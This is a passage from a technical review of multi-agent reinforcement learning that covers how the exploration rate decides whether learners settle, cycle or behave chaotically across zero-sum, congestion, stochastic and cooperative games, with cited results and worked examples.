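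Learning that doesn't settle isn't necessarily worse than even play. When interests conflict strongly but not completely, the agents' strategies oscillate at low exploration, but their average payoff can still be positive. Individual payoffs are hard to predict. Even in fully aligned games, the correlation between players' payoffs from two different starting points approaches zero as the group grows, so a player who does well from one may not do well from the other.

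Bouchaud (2026) uses the game in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* to argue that equilibrium is probably the exception in large economies. Bouchaud presents such models as plausible scenarios and says that economic data do not yet conclusively confirm them. The argument also depends on the interactions averaging to zero. Garnier-Brun and colleagues added a payoff for choosing the same action as the majority. At c = 1 and T near zero, the group began to favour one action once the payoff for joining a unanimous group exceeded σ/2. When this payoff was much larger, everyone quickly learned to choose the same action, which was also the best arrangement. Economies in which most people gain from following a common standard may therefore be much easier to learn than the random game suggests.

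### Two kinds of many-player zero-sum game

In the random zero-sum games that Sanders and colleagues studied, the whole group's payoffs add up to zero, and the critical rate rises with the number of players. If every pair plays its own zero-sum game, the critical rate stays at zero.

| Players p | Correlation within a pair, pairwise game | Critical T, pairwise game | Correlation between any two players, group game | Critical T, group game |
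|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 2.4 |
| 50 | −1 | 0 | −0.02 | 11.3 |

When a player in the pairwise game gains 1 from an opponent, that opponent loses 1 and so has a strong reason to respond. The response counteracts the change that produced the gain. In the group game, the other p−1 players share the loss, so each opponent's response does little to counteract the change.

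The correlation between two players' total payoffs is −1/(p−1) in both the pairwise game and the group game, so total payoffs don't distinguish the two. The correlation is this weak in the pairwise game because most of a player's total comes from meetings with third parties. Learning depends on how the effect of player i's choices on player j's payoffs relates to the effect of j's choices on i's. These effects are exact opposites in the pairwise game, but their correlation is only −1/(p−1) in the group game, because each depends on what everyone else does.

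Players can also share interests within each pair without sharing them across the whole group. At c = 1 in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, the two players in each pair always get equal payoffs from their game with each other, but their total payoffs have a correlation of only 1/(p−1). In the identical-payoff games that Chan and colleagues studied, by contrast, all players want the same outcome for the whole group.

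Whether the critical rate rises with p in a pairwise game depends on what stays fixed. If σ is constant, adding players has no effect. If the stakes of each meeting have a fixed standard deviation a, then σ = 2a√(p−1) and the critical rate becomes

T = (1 + c)·a·√(p−1)

This has the same form as (1+c)√(e(p−1)), the threshold for large random games with many players, again because random influences partly cancel. With 101 players and c = 1, the critical rate is 20a, compared with 100a when every pair gains by matching, so no influences cancel. The critical rate is still zero at c = −1.

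### Built-in preferences make learning more stable

So far, neither action has had an advantage against opponents who play both actions equally often. Chan and Galla also give each player a random built-in preference, which adds a fixed amount hᵢ to the payoff gap between the two actions. The standard deviation of hᵢ across players is Δ.

Players with such preferences no longer settle on choosing both actions equally often. Most still come close when Δ is small, but choose their favourite action nearly all the time when Δ is large.

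This lowers the critical rate, because players who strongly favour one action respond less to changes in payoffs. A small change in log-odds moves a player's lean m in proportion to 1 − m². A player who chooses one action 95% of the time has m = 0.9 and responds about a fifth as much as a player who chooses both actions equally often. Disturbances therefore weaken more as they pass through the group, and less exploration is enough to damp them.

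At c = 0, Chan and Galla's equations give a critical rate of about 0.28σ when Δ = σ/2, compared with 0.5σ without the preferences. In a game they simulated with σ = 1, Δ = 0.5 and moderate competition, the strategies settled at T = 0.2 but kept changing at T = 0.05. Without the preferences, T = 0.2 would be too low for the strategies to settle. Their larger set of simulations with preferences also agreed with the predicted boundary.

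Players with preferences also give up less payoff when they converge. In the original game, players above the critical rate choose at random and earn nothing on average, but players with preferences can converge while still mostly choosing the action that suits them.

### When players may abstain

Chan and Galla then let some players, called "speculators", decide in each round whether to take part, while "producers" always do. Each player has only one way to play, and two players receive payoffs from each other only if both take part. Speculators also pay a fixed cost each time they take part.

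Producers never change their behaviour, so they add a constant amount to each speculator's payoff from playing, which acts like a built-in preference. When playing is free, replacing speculators with producers therefore makes learning more stable. Raising the cost of playing also makes learning more stable, because speculators then play less often and affect one another less.

With a positive cost of playing, however, adding speculators can first destabilise learning and then stabilise it again, as Chan and Galla found at c = −0.5. While speculators are few, they respond mainly to the producers, and each extra speculator also passes on disturbances. When almost everyone is a speculator, there are few producers to profit from, so playing is rarely worth its cost. Speculators then nearly always abstain and hardly respond to small changes in payoffs.

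In simulations with 100 players and T = 0.01, the share of games that settled fell and then rose again, as predicted. Speculators accounted for a relatively small part of the activity in the settled games. So learning in this region can stabilise because most players have stopped taking part, which may not be what a designer wants.

### Competitive networks

In many applications each agent meets only a few of the others. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) studied networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, d, and plays a random two-player game with each. The agents have many actions, unlike those in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game. The payoff correlation c within each pair lies between −1 and 0.

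They use the same method as for large random games, again measuring T relative to typical payoff differences in a two-player game. Learning becomes unstable when

d · ⟨(T/x − dcχ)⁻²⟩ > 1

where x, χ and the angle brackets have the same meaning as in the previous section. The total number of agents doesn't appear. Dividing T and all payoffs by √d turns the condition into the one for two players, so the critical rate is √d times the two-player rate at the same c. It is zero at c = −1 and rises with c to √(ed) at c = 0.

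| Network | Neighbours d | Critical T at c = −1 | Critical T at c = 0, 25 agents | Critical T at c = 0, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Square grid with joined edges | 4 | 0 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Every pair linked | p−1 | 0 | 8.08 | 16.4 |

Adding agents therefore makes learning less stable only if each agent also gets more neighbours and the pairwise games are not exactly zero-sum. The typical threshold grows with the square root of the number of neighbours, while the worst-case neighbour bound grows in proportion to the number itself.

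Hussain and Belardinelli treat a fully linked network as the case that Sanders and colleagues studied. The two thresholds both equal √(e(p−1)) at c = 0, but they differ in zero-sum games with more than two players, for the reason given above.

To test the theory, Hussain and Belardinelli simulated 50 random games at each setting, with 50 actions per agent. They ran each game for 75,000 steps and checked whether the strategies had almost stopped changing over the last 10,000. The exploration needed for every game to settle stayed the same as agents were added to a ring, but rose as they were added to a fully linked network. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors with 50 agents, exploration of T ≈ 0.3 in the original payoff units was enough on a ring, but much more was needed when every pair was linked.

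The measured boundaries were somewhat higher than the predicted ones. Hussain and Belardinelli attribute this to slow runs that would have settled later. The limited number of actions should have the opposite effect, because the theory tends to overestimate the threshold in small games. The simulations therefore support the shape of the boundary better than its exact position. The calculation also assumes that all agents have the same number of neighbours, so it doesn't cover star networks or networks with a few highly connected hubs.

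## Sampled rewards, finite learning steps and changing environments

The thresholds so far come from equations that describe an idealised group of learners. The equations assume that:

- each learning step is tiny
- agents see average payoffs, without sampling noise
- agents find out what every action would have paid
- agents choose by the softmax rule
- the payoffs stay the same throughout.

Agents that learn in small steps come close to meeting the first two assumptions, because small steps also average out noise. Dropping any of the other three assumptions can change the outcome, no matter how small the steps are.

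### Steps that overshoot

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, studied a large population whose members repeatedly choose between two resources, such as two roads. Let x be the share of agents on the first road, and suppose that this road costs S(x − b) more than the second. The costs are then equal when x = b, and S grows with total traffic. The log-odds z of choosing the first road follow

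z(t+1) = (1 − α)z(t) − βS(x(t) − b)

With tiny steps, this becomes dz/dt = −S(x − b) − Tz. The right-hand side decreases as z increases, so there is only one resting point and z converges to it from any starting value, even at T = 0.

With larger steps, all the agents react at once to the same difference in cost, and they can overshoot. Each step multiplies a small deviation from the resting point x* by

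1 − α − βSx*(1 − x*)

If this number is below −1, the new deviation is larger than the one the agents were correcting. When the roads are identical (b = 1/2), x* is also 1/2, and the resting point is stable only if α + βS/4 < 2. Substituting β = α/T gives

T > αS / (4(2 − α))

At α = 1, the resting point is stable only if T exceeds S/4. At α = 0.1, the threshold is only about S/76, and it falls to zero as α does. Bielawski and colleagues prove that whenever the resting point is stable, agents converge to it from any start in which they use both roads.

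With two identical roads, no forgetting (α = 0) and βS = 10, the resting point is unstable. Eventually, 86% of the agents use one road in one round and 86% use the other road in the next, though each road still carries half the traffic on average. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) restates the general result. Without forgetting, the resting point attracts every such start as long as βS is at most 2/(b(1 − b)). Above that value the shares may cycle or become chaotic, but their average over time still tends to b.

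Average traffic can match the equilibrium while the average cost is higher than at equilibrium. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, show that long-run averages of costs and payoffs can be predictable even when the round-by-round behaviour is chaotic. They also prove that the average of any quantity that curves upwards as a function of x, such as total travel cost, is at least its equilibrium value. In the alternating example, total travel cost averages about 50% more than at equilibrium.

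Forgetting makes the resting point in this game unstable at a lower βS, but the behaviour beyond that point is milder. With b = 0.4, the resting point becomes unstable at βS ≈ 8.3 without forgetting and at about 6.1 when α = 0.5. As β rises further, the behaviour of agents who don't forget goes through longer and longer cycles and then becomes chaotic, while agents with α = 0.5 only alternate between two states. For very large βS, almost every start leads to a two-round cycle if b lies between (1 − α)/(2 − α) and 1/(2 − α), and the behaviour is chaotic if b lies outside this range.

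T alone therefore doesn't determine stability when steps are large. Agents can raise T = α/β by choosing more randomly, which lowers β and makes them less likely to overshoot. They can also raise T by forgetting faster, which increases α and makes the resting point unstable at a lower β.

With a second kind of memory, local stability may no longer imply convergence from every start. Metaxas and Sapsis added a shared, slowly changing belief about the risk of a rare disaster on one road. In their model, a stable equilibrium can coexist with cycles or chaos, so a group may not settle unless it starts near the equilibrium.

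Hussain and colleagues proved their bound T > δ(p−1) for the smooth dynamics and left the effect of step size to later research. Small steps don't rule out chaos. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* reports that chaos appears in the smooth dynamics of rock-paper-scissors as memory loss decreases.

### Learning only from the chosen action

In standard Q-learning, an agent that plays action i and receives reward r changes only that action's Q-value:

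Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α[r + γ maxⱼ Qⱼ − Qᵢ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) point out that the usual derivation of the smooth equations implicitly assumes that agents update every Q-value at every step.

When they don't, an action's Q-value changes on average at a rate proportional to how often the agent plays it. The resting points are still the same QREs, because at rest the gaps between Q-values equal the gaps between payoffs. But the path towards them can be very different, because the Q-value of an action the agent rarely plays goes out of date.

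Goll and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma from the section on coordination games, in which each agent receives a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Suppose γ = 0, T = 0.5, and both agents currently value cooperation at 3 and defection at 1. Each then defects only about once in 56 rounds, so they learn slowly that defecting against a cooperator gives a reward of 5. Goll and colleagues found that cooperation in this game can last so long that it looks permanent, although it is only a slow transient.

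A high discount factor makes outdated Q-values more harmful. At γ = 0.9, a constant payoff of 3 gives a Q-value of 30, so an old estimate can be wrong by many times the payoff gap between the actions. As Goll and colleagues raised γ, the only resting point became unstable and the agents settled into a cycle around it. The earlier proof that two-player, two-action games have no cycles doesn't apply here, because these agents have four Q-values that change separately instead of two log-odds.

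One common remedy is frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls defined in 2010. It divides the learning rate by the probability of the chosen action, so rarely used actions get larger updates. Another common remedy is batch learning, in which agents keep their strategies fixed for many rounds and then update from the averages. Goll and colleagues cite tests in which the idealised equations matched batch learners with about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds per batch, but not with fewer.

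### What convergence means when noise persists

If agents learn from single results at a constant learning rate, their strategies never completely stop changing. In *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how much time agents spend near different strategies.

In two example games, each of two players picks a number and adjusts it in the direction that raises their own payoff. In the first game, one player's payoff is −x₁x₂ and the other's is x₁x₂, so without noise the players circle the equilibrium at zero. In the second game, each player does best by choosing zero whatever the other does, so without noise both converge to zero. With random shocks of strength σ added to every adjustment, the average squared distance from equilibrium in the first game grows as 2σ²t, and the expected time for the players to get closer to equilibrium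 than they started is infinite. In the second game, the average squared distance levels off at σ².

The same split holds for two broad classes of games. Lotidis and colleagues call a game null-monotone if the sum that defined monotone games earlier, Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)·[uₖ(x) − uₖ(y)], is always zero. Matching pennies is one example. Noise in these games drives the strategies away from a mixed equilibrium and towards the edges of the strategy space. In strongly monotone games, the sum is negative by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between x and y, and strategies keep returning to the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. With a constant learning rate, they spend most of their time within a radius of the equilibrium that scales with the square root of that rate.

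Lotidis and colleagues prove that, in a strongly monotone game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the strategies converge to a unique long-run distribution. The probability of finding them in any given region approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on where they started, but they can still occasionally move far from the equilibrium. A learning rate that falls to zero can make the strategies settle at a point, but learning then becomes extremely slow.

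Exploration moves matching pennies from the first class towards the second, because the entropy bonus adds a pull towards even play. The theorems don't directly cover Q-learners who forget, but a calculation near even play shows the same pattern. Suppose that both agents learn what each action would have paid against the opponent's actual choice. With stakes a, the observed payoff gap is then 2a or −2a, when its true average is close to zero. Adding this noise to the earlier equations for z₁ and z₂ gives a typical deviation in each agent's log-odds of

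a√(2α) / T

With a = 1, T = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the result is 0.28, so an agent's probability of playing Heads typically lies between about 43% and 57%. If α is a hundred times smaller, the range narrows to about 49.3% to 50.7%. The formula holds only while the deviation is small. Any positive T makes the averaged dynamics converge, but sampled learning stays close to even play only if T is well above a√(2α).

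In games with several stable outcomes, noise can instead move agents from one outcome to another. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied Q-learners who update from batches of B interactions, so that the noise in their updates shrinks as 1/√B. In a stag hunt where the agents started at mutual defection, they switched to cooperation faster with smaller batches. For agents who learn by playing against copies of themselves, the rate of switching between outcomes falls exponentially as B grows. Noisy learners below the critical exploration rate may therefore eventually reach outcomes that don't depend on where they started, but with large batches this can take far longer than any practical run.

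### Softmax and ε-greedy choice

Many practical learners are ε-greedy, meaning they choose at random with probability ε and otherwise play the action with the highest Q-value. A softmax agent tries an inferior action less often the worse it is, while an ε-greedy agent tries all inferior actions equally often. Unlike T, ε has no payoff units, so a threshold for T can't be converted into one for ε.

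An ε-greedy strategy changes abruptly when two Q-values cross. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) derives the smooth limit of ε-greedy learning in the prisoner's dilemma and finds that the direction of learning jumps wherever the Q-values of the two actions are equal. These jumps make the rule harder to analyse. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) says its authors know of no results on how fast ε-greedy Q-learning converges, even for a single learner, despite the method's popularity.

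ε-greedy and softmax learners also differ in their resting points. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) defines an ε-greedy Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible among strategies that act at random with probability ε. In matching pennies, no pair of greedy actions is such an equilibrium at any ε below 1, because one player would always gain by switching. Softmax learners in the same game converge at any positive temperature T.

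At a tie between Q-values, ε-greedy learners can also settle where softmax learners would not. Geng and colleagues show this in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs a player k and gives the other player a benefit v. A softmax agent at rest cooperates less than half the time at any T, because defecting always pays k more. But ε-greedy agents who start with high enough Q-values can get stuck at a point where they mostly cooperate, provided that

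ε < 1 − √(k/v)

With v = 5 and k = 1, this means any ε below about 0.55. When defection has the higher Q-value, both agents mostly defect and receive low rewards. They update defection's Q-value most often, so it soon drops below cooperation's. Both then mostly cooperate, their occasional defections bring high rewards, and defection's Q-value catches up. These reversals keep the two Q-values tied. Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to insufficient exploration, since defection is still the better action.

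### Which equilibria Q-learners occupy for longest

With a constant ε and a constant learning rate, agents keep moving between equilibria. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, measured how much time they spend in each one. Their two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember the previous round. This game has up to three equilibria in which both agents use the same strategy:

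- **All-defect:** always defect.
- **Grim trigger:** cooperate only if both cooperated in the last round.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift:** cooperate if both made the same choice in the last round, and defect otherwise.

Agents leave an equilibrium when chance results reverse the order of two Q-values, which is less likely when the gap between them is large. For each equilibrium, Meylahn and Schäfer calculated the smallest such gap across the four possible previous rounds. They then predicted that cooperation dominates when this gap is larger for win-stay, lose-shift than for all-defect. Scale the payoffs so that a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0, and let g be the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their condition becomes

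γ > 2(1 − g) / ((1 − ε)[2g − ε(1 + g)])

With g = 0.7, cooperation requires a discount factor above 0.43 when ε is close to zero, 0.54 when ε = 0.1 and 0.71 when ε = 0.2. More exploration therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain in this game.

The formula was tested at 13,680 parameter settings, with ten starts each and 200 million rounds per run. Below the boundary, agents spent most of their time in all-defect. Above it, they mostly used cooperative strategies, including always cooperating and win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger was almost absent.

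Meylahn and Schäfer scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near and above the boundary, agents spent considerable time with one cooperating and the other defecting. The formula therefore predicts when mutual defection stops dominating better than it predicts when mutual cooperation takes over.

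Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the long-run shares of time do not depend on the start. They prove that at a low enough learning rate, agents keep returning to every pair of strategies that are each a best response to some strategy. When ε and α were small, the shares often still depended on the start after 200 million rounds, so the main tests used values of at least 0.1.

### Games that move between states

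In many applications, agents' actions affect which game they play next. Theorists model this as a stochastic game, which has several states, each with its own payoffs, and in which the agents' actions influence the next state. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* derives the learning equations for this case.

Each agent has two parts. The critic estimates Q(s,i), the discounted long-run reward from choosing action i in state s, and updates only the action and state that just occurred. The actor then adjusts the strategy for each state:

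x′(s,i) ∝ x(s,i) · exp{α_X [Q(s,i) − T ln x(s,i)]}

This has the same form as the softmax update in the first section, with β = α_X and α = α_X·T, but long-run values replace immediate payoffs. The derivation assumes that the critic learns much faster than the actor, so the value estimates stay current even for rarely used actions. For small steps, the log-odds z between actions follow

dz/dt = D(z) − Tz

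where D(z) lists the gaps between the actions' long-run values.

At T = 0, learning may stretch or fold any region of starting strategies, but it preserves the region's weighted volume in log-odds. The weight at each point is det(I − γP), where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states. With K states, this weight lies between (1 − γ)^K and (1 + γ)^K, so the region can't shrink to a point. No fully mixed equilibrium can therefore attract all nearby starting strategies. Agents can still converge to pure strategies, which are infinitely far away in log-odds.

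Exploration removes this obstacle by shrinking the volume. An equilibrium is stable exactly when

T > the largest growth rate of small deviations caused by the value gaps

The growth rate is the largest real part of any eigenvalue of the derivative of D at the equilibrium. This generalises the test for even play in the two-player games, but it guarantees convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium. T also has to be judged against long-run values here, which at γ = 0.95 can be 20 times as large as single-round payoffs.

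The first experiment is a matching pennies game with two states. In state A, the first agent gets 1 if the coins match and the second gets 1 if they don't. In state B, the roles are reversed. The state changes whenever the first agent plays Heads. Without exploration, the strategies follow closed loops at a discount factor of γ = 0 and more complicated paths at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.95 the paths are chaotic, and changing the starting probabilities by 0.001 eventually leads to completely different paths. With exploration at T = 0.1, nearby paths converged at every discount factor tested. At γ = 0.95, ten random starts all led to even play in both states.

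In the second experiment, exploration changes which outcome the agents reach. The prosperous state is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. Any defection moves both players to a degraded state where they earn nothing, and they return to the prosperous state with probability 0.05 per round. The table gives the stable outcomes at γ = 0.9. The cooperation probabilities come from solving the model's resting-point condition.

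| T | Probability of cooperating in the prosperous state | Effect of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 or nearly 1 | About half of all starts lead to cooperation |
| 1.5 | Nearly 1 | Every start leads to cooperation |
| 3 | 0.52 or nearly 1 | Only very cooperative starts keep cooperation high |
| 5.5 | 0.51 | Every start leads to nearly random play |

Exploration helps because it moves defectors' probability of cooperating towards one half. Once both players cooperate with a probability above about 0.48, prosperity lasts long enough for cooperation to have the higher long-run value, and the players then learn to cooperate. By the same condition, cooperation is the only stable outcome for T between about 0.9 and 2.0.

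This benefit depends on how much the players value the future. At γ = 0.5, cooperation has the higher value only when both players cooperate more than 64% of the time. Exploration pulls them only towards 50%, so there is always a resting point at which they cooperate less than half the time. More exploration can favour cooperation here, unlike in the game that Meylahn and Schäfer studied, but only within a limited range and when the players are patient.

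### Independent Q-learning at larger scale

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) tested learners that use neural networks instead of tables of Q-values. Between 2 and 288 agents had to reach a single goal on a square grid. Yamaguchi varied the grid's width from 8 to 32 cells and the density of agents from about 3% to 50% of the cells, and ran each of the 19 combinations 50 times.

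The resulting map is based on the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal and on how much the errors in the learners' value predictions varied during training. Agents coordinated reliably and learned stably on small, sparsely filled grids, but almost never all reached the goal on large or crowded ones. Coordination repeatedly formed and broke down in a fragile region between these two. Yamaguchi attributes the breakdowns to agents changing one another's environment as they learn.

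Yamaguchi used the same exploration schedule in every condition. The exploration rate ε started at 1 and fell by 2% per episode until it reached its minimum of 0.01, after about 230 of up to 1,500 episodes. The agents did not explore during the tests. The map therefore shows how coordination changes with crowding and grid size under that schedule. It can't show whether more exploration would have stabilised the fragile region, or whether a critical exploration rate exists there.

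Some of the apparent collapse may also come from the success measure, which becomes stricter as groups grow. If each of 256 agents reached the goal 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would arrive in about 8% of episodes. In a large group, an episode can also end before the last agents arrive, because it stops once the total reward reaches 0.8 per agent.

Although the agents were called independent, they shared one neural network and one store of past experience. They could behave differently in the same situation only because each agent's input included an identity number. When Yamaguchi removed these numbers, the three regions disappeared. The map may therefore look different for agents that learn separately, as the agents in the theory do.

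## Setting the exploration rate in multi-agent training

Enough exploration gives learning a single outcome, but it also makes agents choose worse actions more often. In the game of Heads and Tails with a = 1, two agents who explore at T = 0.5 earn about 0.92 each on average, close to the maximum of 1. They earn about 0.50 at T = 0.8 and 0.28 at T = 0.9. From T = 1 upwards, the outcome no longer depends on where the agents start, but they earn 0 on average. Because both outcomes at low T are equally good, exploring this much only makes the result predictable, and the agents lose all the benefit of coordinating.

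### The price of a single outcome

The loss in payoff is much smaller when one outcome is better than the other. In *DICE*, a proposal for coordinating language-model agents, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which both players receive 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and nothing if they differ. They found numerically that the stable outcome near R disappears at an exploration rate of T ≈ 0.261. Solving the QRE condition shows that players who start near R earn about 0.50 each just below that rate, while just above it every start leads to the outcome near L, where they earn about 0.95 each.

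Chan and colleagues suggested the critical exploration rate with this kind of rescue in mind. Their two alternatives, maximising the total payoff or that of the worst-off player, both require a T close to zero in Heads and Tails. In the game of L and R, they do so only if the designer can make the players start near L. If the start is unknown and might be bad, the critical rate is the better choice.

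A designer who doesn't know the critical rate has to rely on a bound, and a cautious bound can make the agents explore much more than convergence requires. The table shows two bounds for the game of L and R.

| Exploration rate T | Where it comes from | Probability of L | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.261 | Actual critical rate | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| 0.425 | Sufficient condition that Xie and colleagues calculate | 0.855 | 0.75 |
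| 1 | Influence bound δ(p−1) | 0.565 | 0.45 |

Players who choose actions at random earn 0.425, so players using the exploration rate set by the influence bound do little better than chance. They can recover the loss by lowering T again once they have left R, but in the stag hunt this left the players at the worse outcome.

### When unsettled play earns more

Making learning converge can reduce agents' payoffs even in a game with only one equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues prove a theorem about this for pairwise games in their 2023 paper on monotone games. An agent's regret is the extra payoff it would have had by playing the best fixed strategy throughout. If the agents' total regret per unit of time tends to zero, and their strategies average out to a Nash equilibrium, even if they never settle there, then their total payoff, averaged over time, is at least the total at that equilibrium.

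The proof compares what each agent earns with what it would have earned by always playing its average strategy. If the agent has no regret, it earns at least that much. In a pairwise game, this fixed strategy earns the same on average against opponents who keep changing as it would against their average strategies. The agents' combined payoff is therefore at least what it would be if everyone played their average strategies, which form the equilibrium.

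The theorem guarantees only that the learners' total is at least the equilibrium total. Hussain and colleagues describe this as learning outperforming the equilibrium, and they apply it to monotone games in particular, but in a monotone pairwise game the two totals must be equal. The sum that defines monotone games, averaged over time, becomes the learners' total minus the equilibrium total. This difference can't be positive in a monotone game, and by the theorem it can't be negative either. Strict gains therefore require a game that isn't monotone.

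They also warn that one agent might lose out while the total stays high. This can happen if only the total regret vanishes. Under the replicator equation, however, each agent's own regret vanishes, so the proof applies to each agent separately.

Agents can gain a lot from low exploration in Mismatching Pennies, which is not monotone. The three agents earn 2 in total at the Nash equilibrium and 3 in any outcome where one agent's choice differs from the other two. At very low exploration, their cycle runs close to those outcomes. At the critical rate of about 0.36, where learning starts to settle, they earn about 2.14 at the QRE. Hussain and colleagues saw total payoffs fall as exploration rose in their simulations of this game and of a three-player version of the Shapley game. Even among runs that settled, those that took longer to do so earned more.

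They then simulated 35 random games with five actions per player, for groups of five and seven agents, using ten starting points per game. The total payoff fell on average as the exploration rate T rose, though not in every game. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of whether learning settles. Highly exploratory agents play almost at random and earn roughly the average payoff in the table, so the total would probably fall as T rises even if learning settled at every rate.

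### Competitive training

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' total payoff is fixed, so convergence can't lower it. A Nash equilibrium is also worth reaching because it guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent. However, the exploration that stops the agents from cycling also moves the point they converge to away from the Nash equilibrium, which makes the exploration rate difficult to set.

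An entropy bonus pulls each agent towards choosing all actions equally often. A more general method pulls it towards a reference policy r, which changes the resting point to

xᵢ = rᵢ exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ rⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

With a uniform reference policy r, this is the ordinary quantal response equilibrium (QRE). The trainer can approach a Nash equilibrium by lowering the exploration rate T. Alternatively, the trainer can keep T fixed, wait for learning to settle, make the resulting policy the new reference, and repeat. If the policy stops changing between rounds, the reference no longer shifts it, so all the actions a player uses must have equal payoffs, as in a Nash equilibrium.

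The lopsided matching pennies game from the first section, with payoffs of 2, 1 and −1, illustrates this. Both players choose their first action with probability 0.4 in the Nash equilibrium. In the table, the reference starts uniform and T stays at 1.

| Round | First player's probability of the first action | Second player's probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 |
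| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 |
| 8 | 0.404 | 0.400 |

After eight rounds the players are about as close to the equilibrium as a fixed uniform reference would bring them at T = 0.05.

Both ideas were in use by 2022. Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent, which pulls the agent towards a reference policy and keeps each step small by also pulling it towards its current policy. DeepMind trained its Stratego program DeepNash with regularised Nash dynamics, which replaces the reference policy in rounds, as described above.

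More recent work sharpens the condition for settling. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study an update with an entropy bonus of weight T and a penalty of weight K for moving away from the current policy. Rearranging it gives exactly the discrete Q-learning update from the first section, with memory loss α = T/(T + K). The penalty for moving is thus another way to describe memory. They prove that in a two-player zero-sum game with payoff table R, learning that starts near the equilibrium converges to it if

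T(T + 2K) > ‖R‖²/4

where ‖R‖ is the norm of the table. For matching pennies with stakes a, this becomes

T > a√(α/(2 − α))

The threshold falls to zero as the steps shrink, which agrees with the theorem for the smooth dynamics. At α = 1, where agents jump straight to their softmax response, the threshold equals *a*.

For magnetic mirror descent, the corresponding condition is TK > ‖R‖². In matching pennies with a = 1 and K = 1, this requires T above 4, while the new condition requires T above about 0.41. The new condition applies only to starting points near the equilibrium, whereas the older one applies to all of them, but in simulations of this game the new boundary matched where learning began to converge. With K = 1, strategies converged at T = 0.5 and cycled at T = 0.3.

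Ota and colleagues then trained neural networks by self-play on Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. Their algorithm, KLENT, uses no tree search during training. It needed 75 million simulator evaluations to reach an average win rate of 50% against fixed, previously trained opponents, while Gumbel AlphaZero, the strongest alternative they tested, needed 300 million. After 800 million evaluations, and with tree search allowed during the matches, KLENT won 77% of games on average and Gumbel AlphaZero won 54%. The advantage was largest in Go and Hex, where there are many legal moves and search takes a lot of computation.

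The evidence about exploration comes from experiments that removed one term at a time. Without the entropy bonus, performance fell in all five games. In Animal Shogi, the win rate climbed to 75% and then declined, while the policy became almost deterministic. Without the penalty on policy changes, policies changed more abruptly and performance also fell, especially in Go. Both terms helped, but a win rate against fixed opponents doesn't measure the distance to a Nash equilibrium.

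KLENT kept T = 0.03 and K = 0.1 in every game, where a win scored 1 and a loss scored −1. Those weights would be far too low for matching pennies with the same stakes, since T(T + 2K) is about 0.007 and the condition requires more than 1. They can work in board games because only one player moves at a time. Ota and colleagues prove that in a game of limited length the policy converges to the regularised equilibrium, first at the final moves and then at earlier ones. Once the value of every later position has settled, the player to move faces an ordinary decision with fixed payoffs. This argument doesn't extend to games with simultaneous moves, where the weights must exceed a threshold.

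### Cooperative training

In cooperative training, exploration can help agents agree on a convention and keep to it. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* compares learners that compute a Nash equilibrium at every stage with learners that compute a QRE. Both estimate values with linear functions instead of deep networks. One of the two test environments is Overcooked, where two agents share a small kitchen and earn a reward of 20 for each soup they deliver.

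The Nash-based agents learned more slowly and ended with lower team returns than the QRE agents. According to the paper, this is because a kitchen has several workable divisions of labour, and small errors in the estimated payoffs can switch the Nash calculation from one to another between stages. A QRE changes smoothly with the payoffs, so agents using it keep their roles.

That smoothness depends on the exploration rate, although the paper treats the regularised equilibrium as unique at every stage. Its own example of an unstable game pays both players 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is Heads and Tails with a = 0.5 and a constant added to every payoff, so it has a single QRE only if T is at least 0.5. Below that rate, a QRE calculation can also jump between outcomes.

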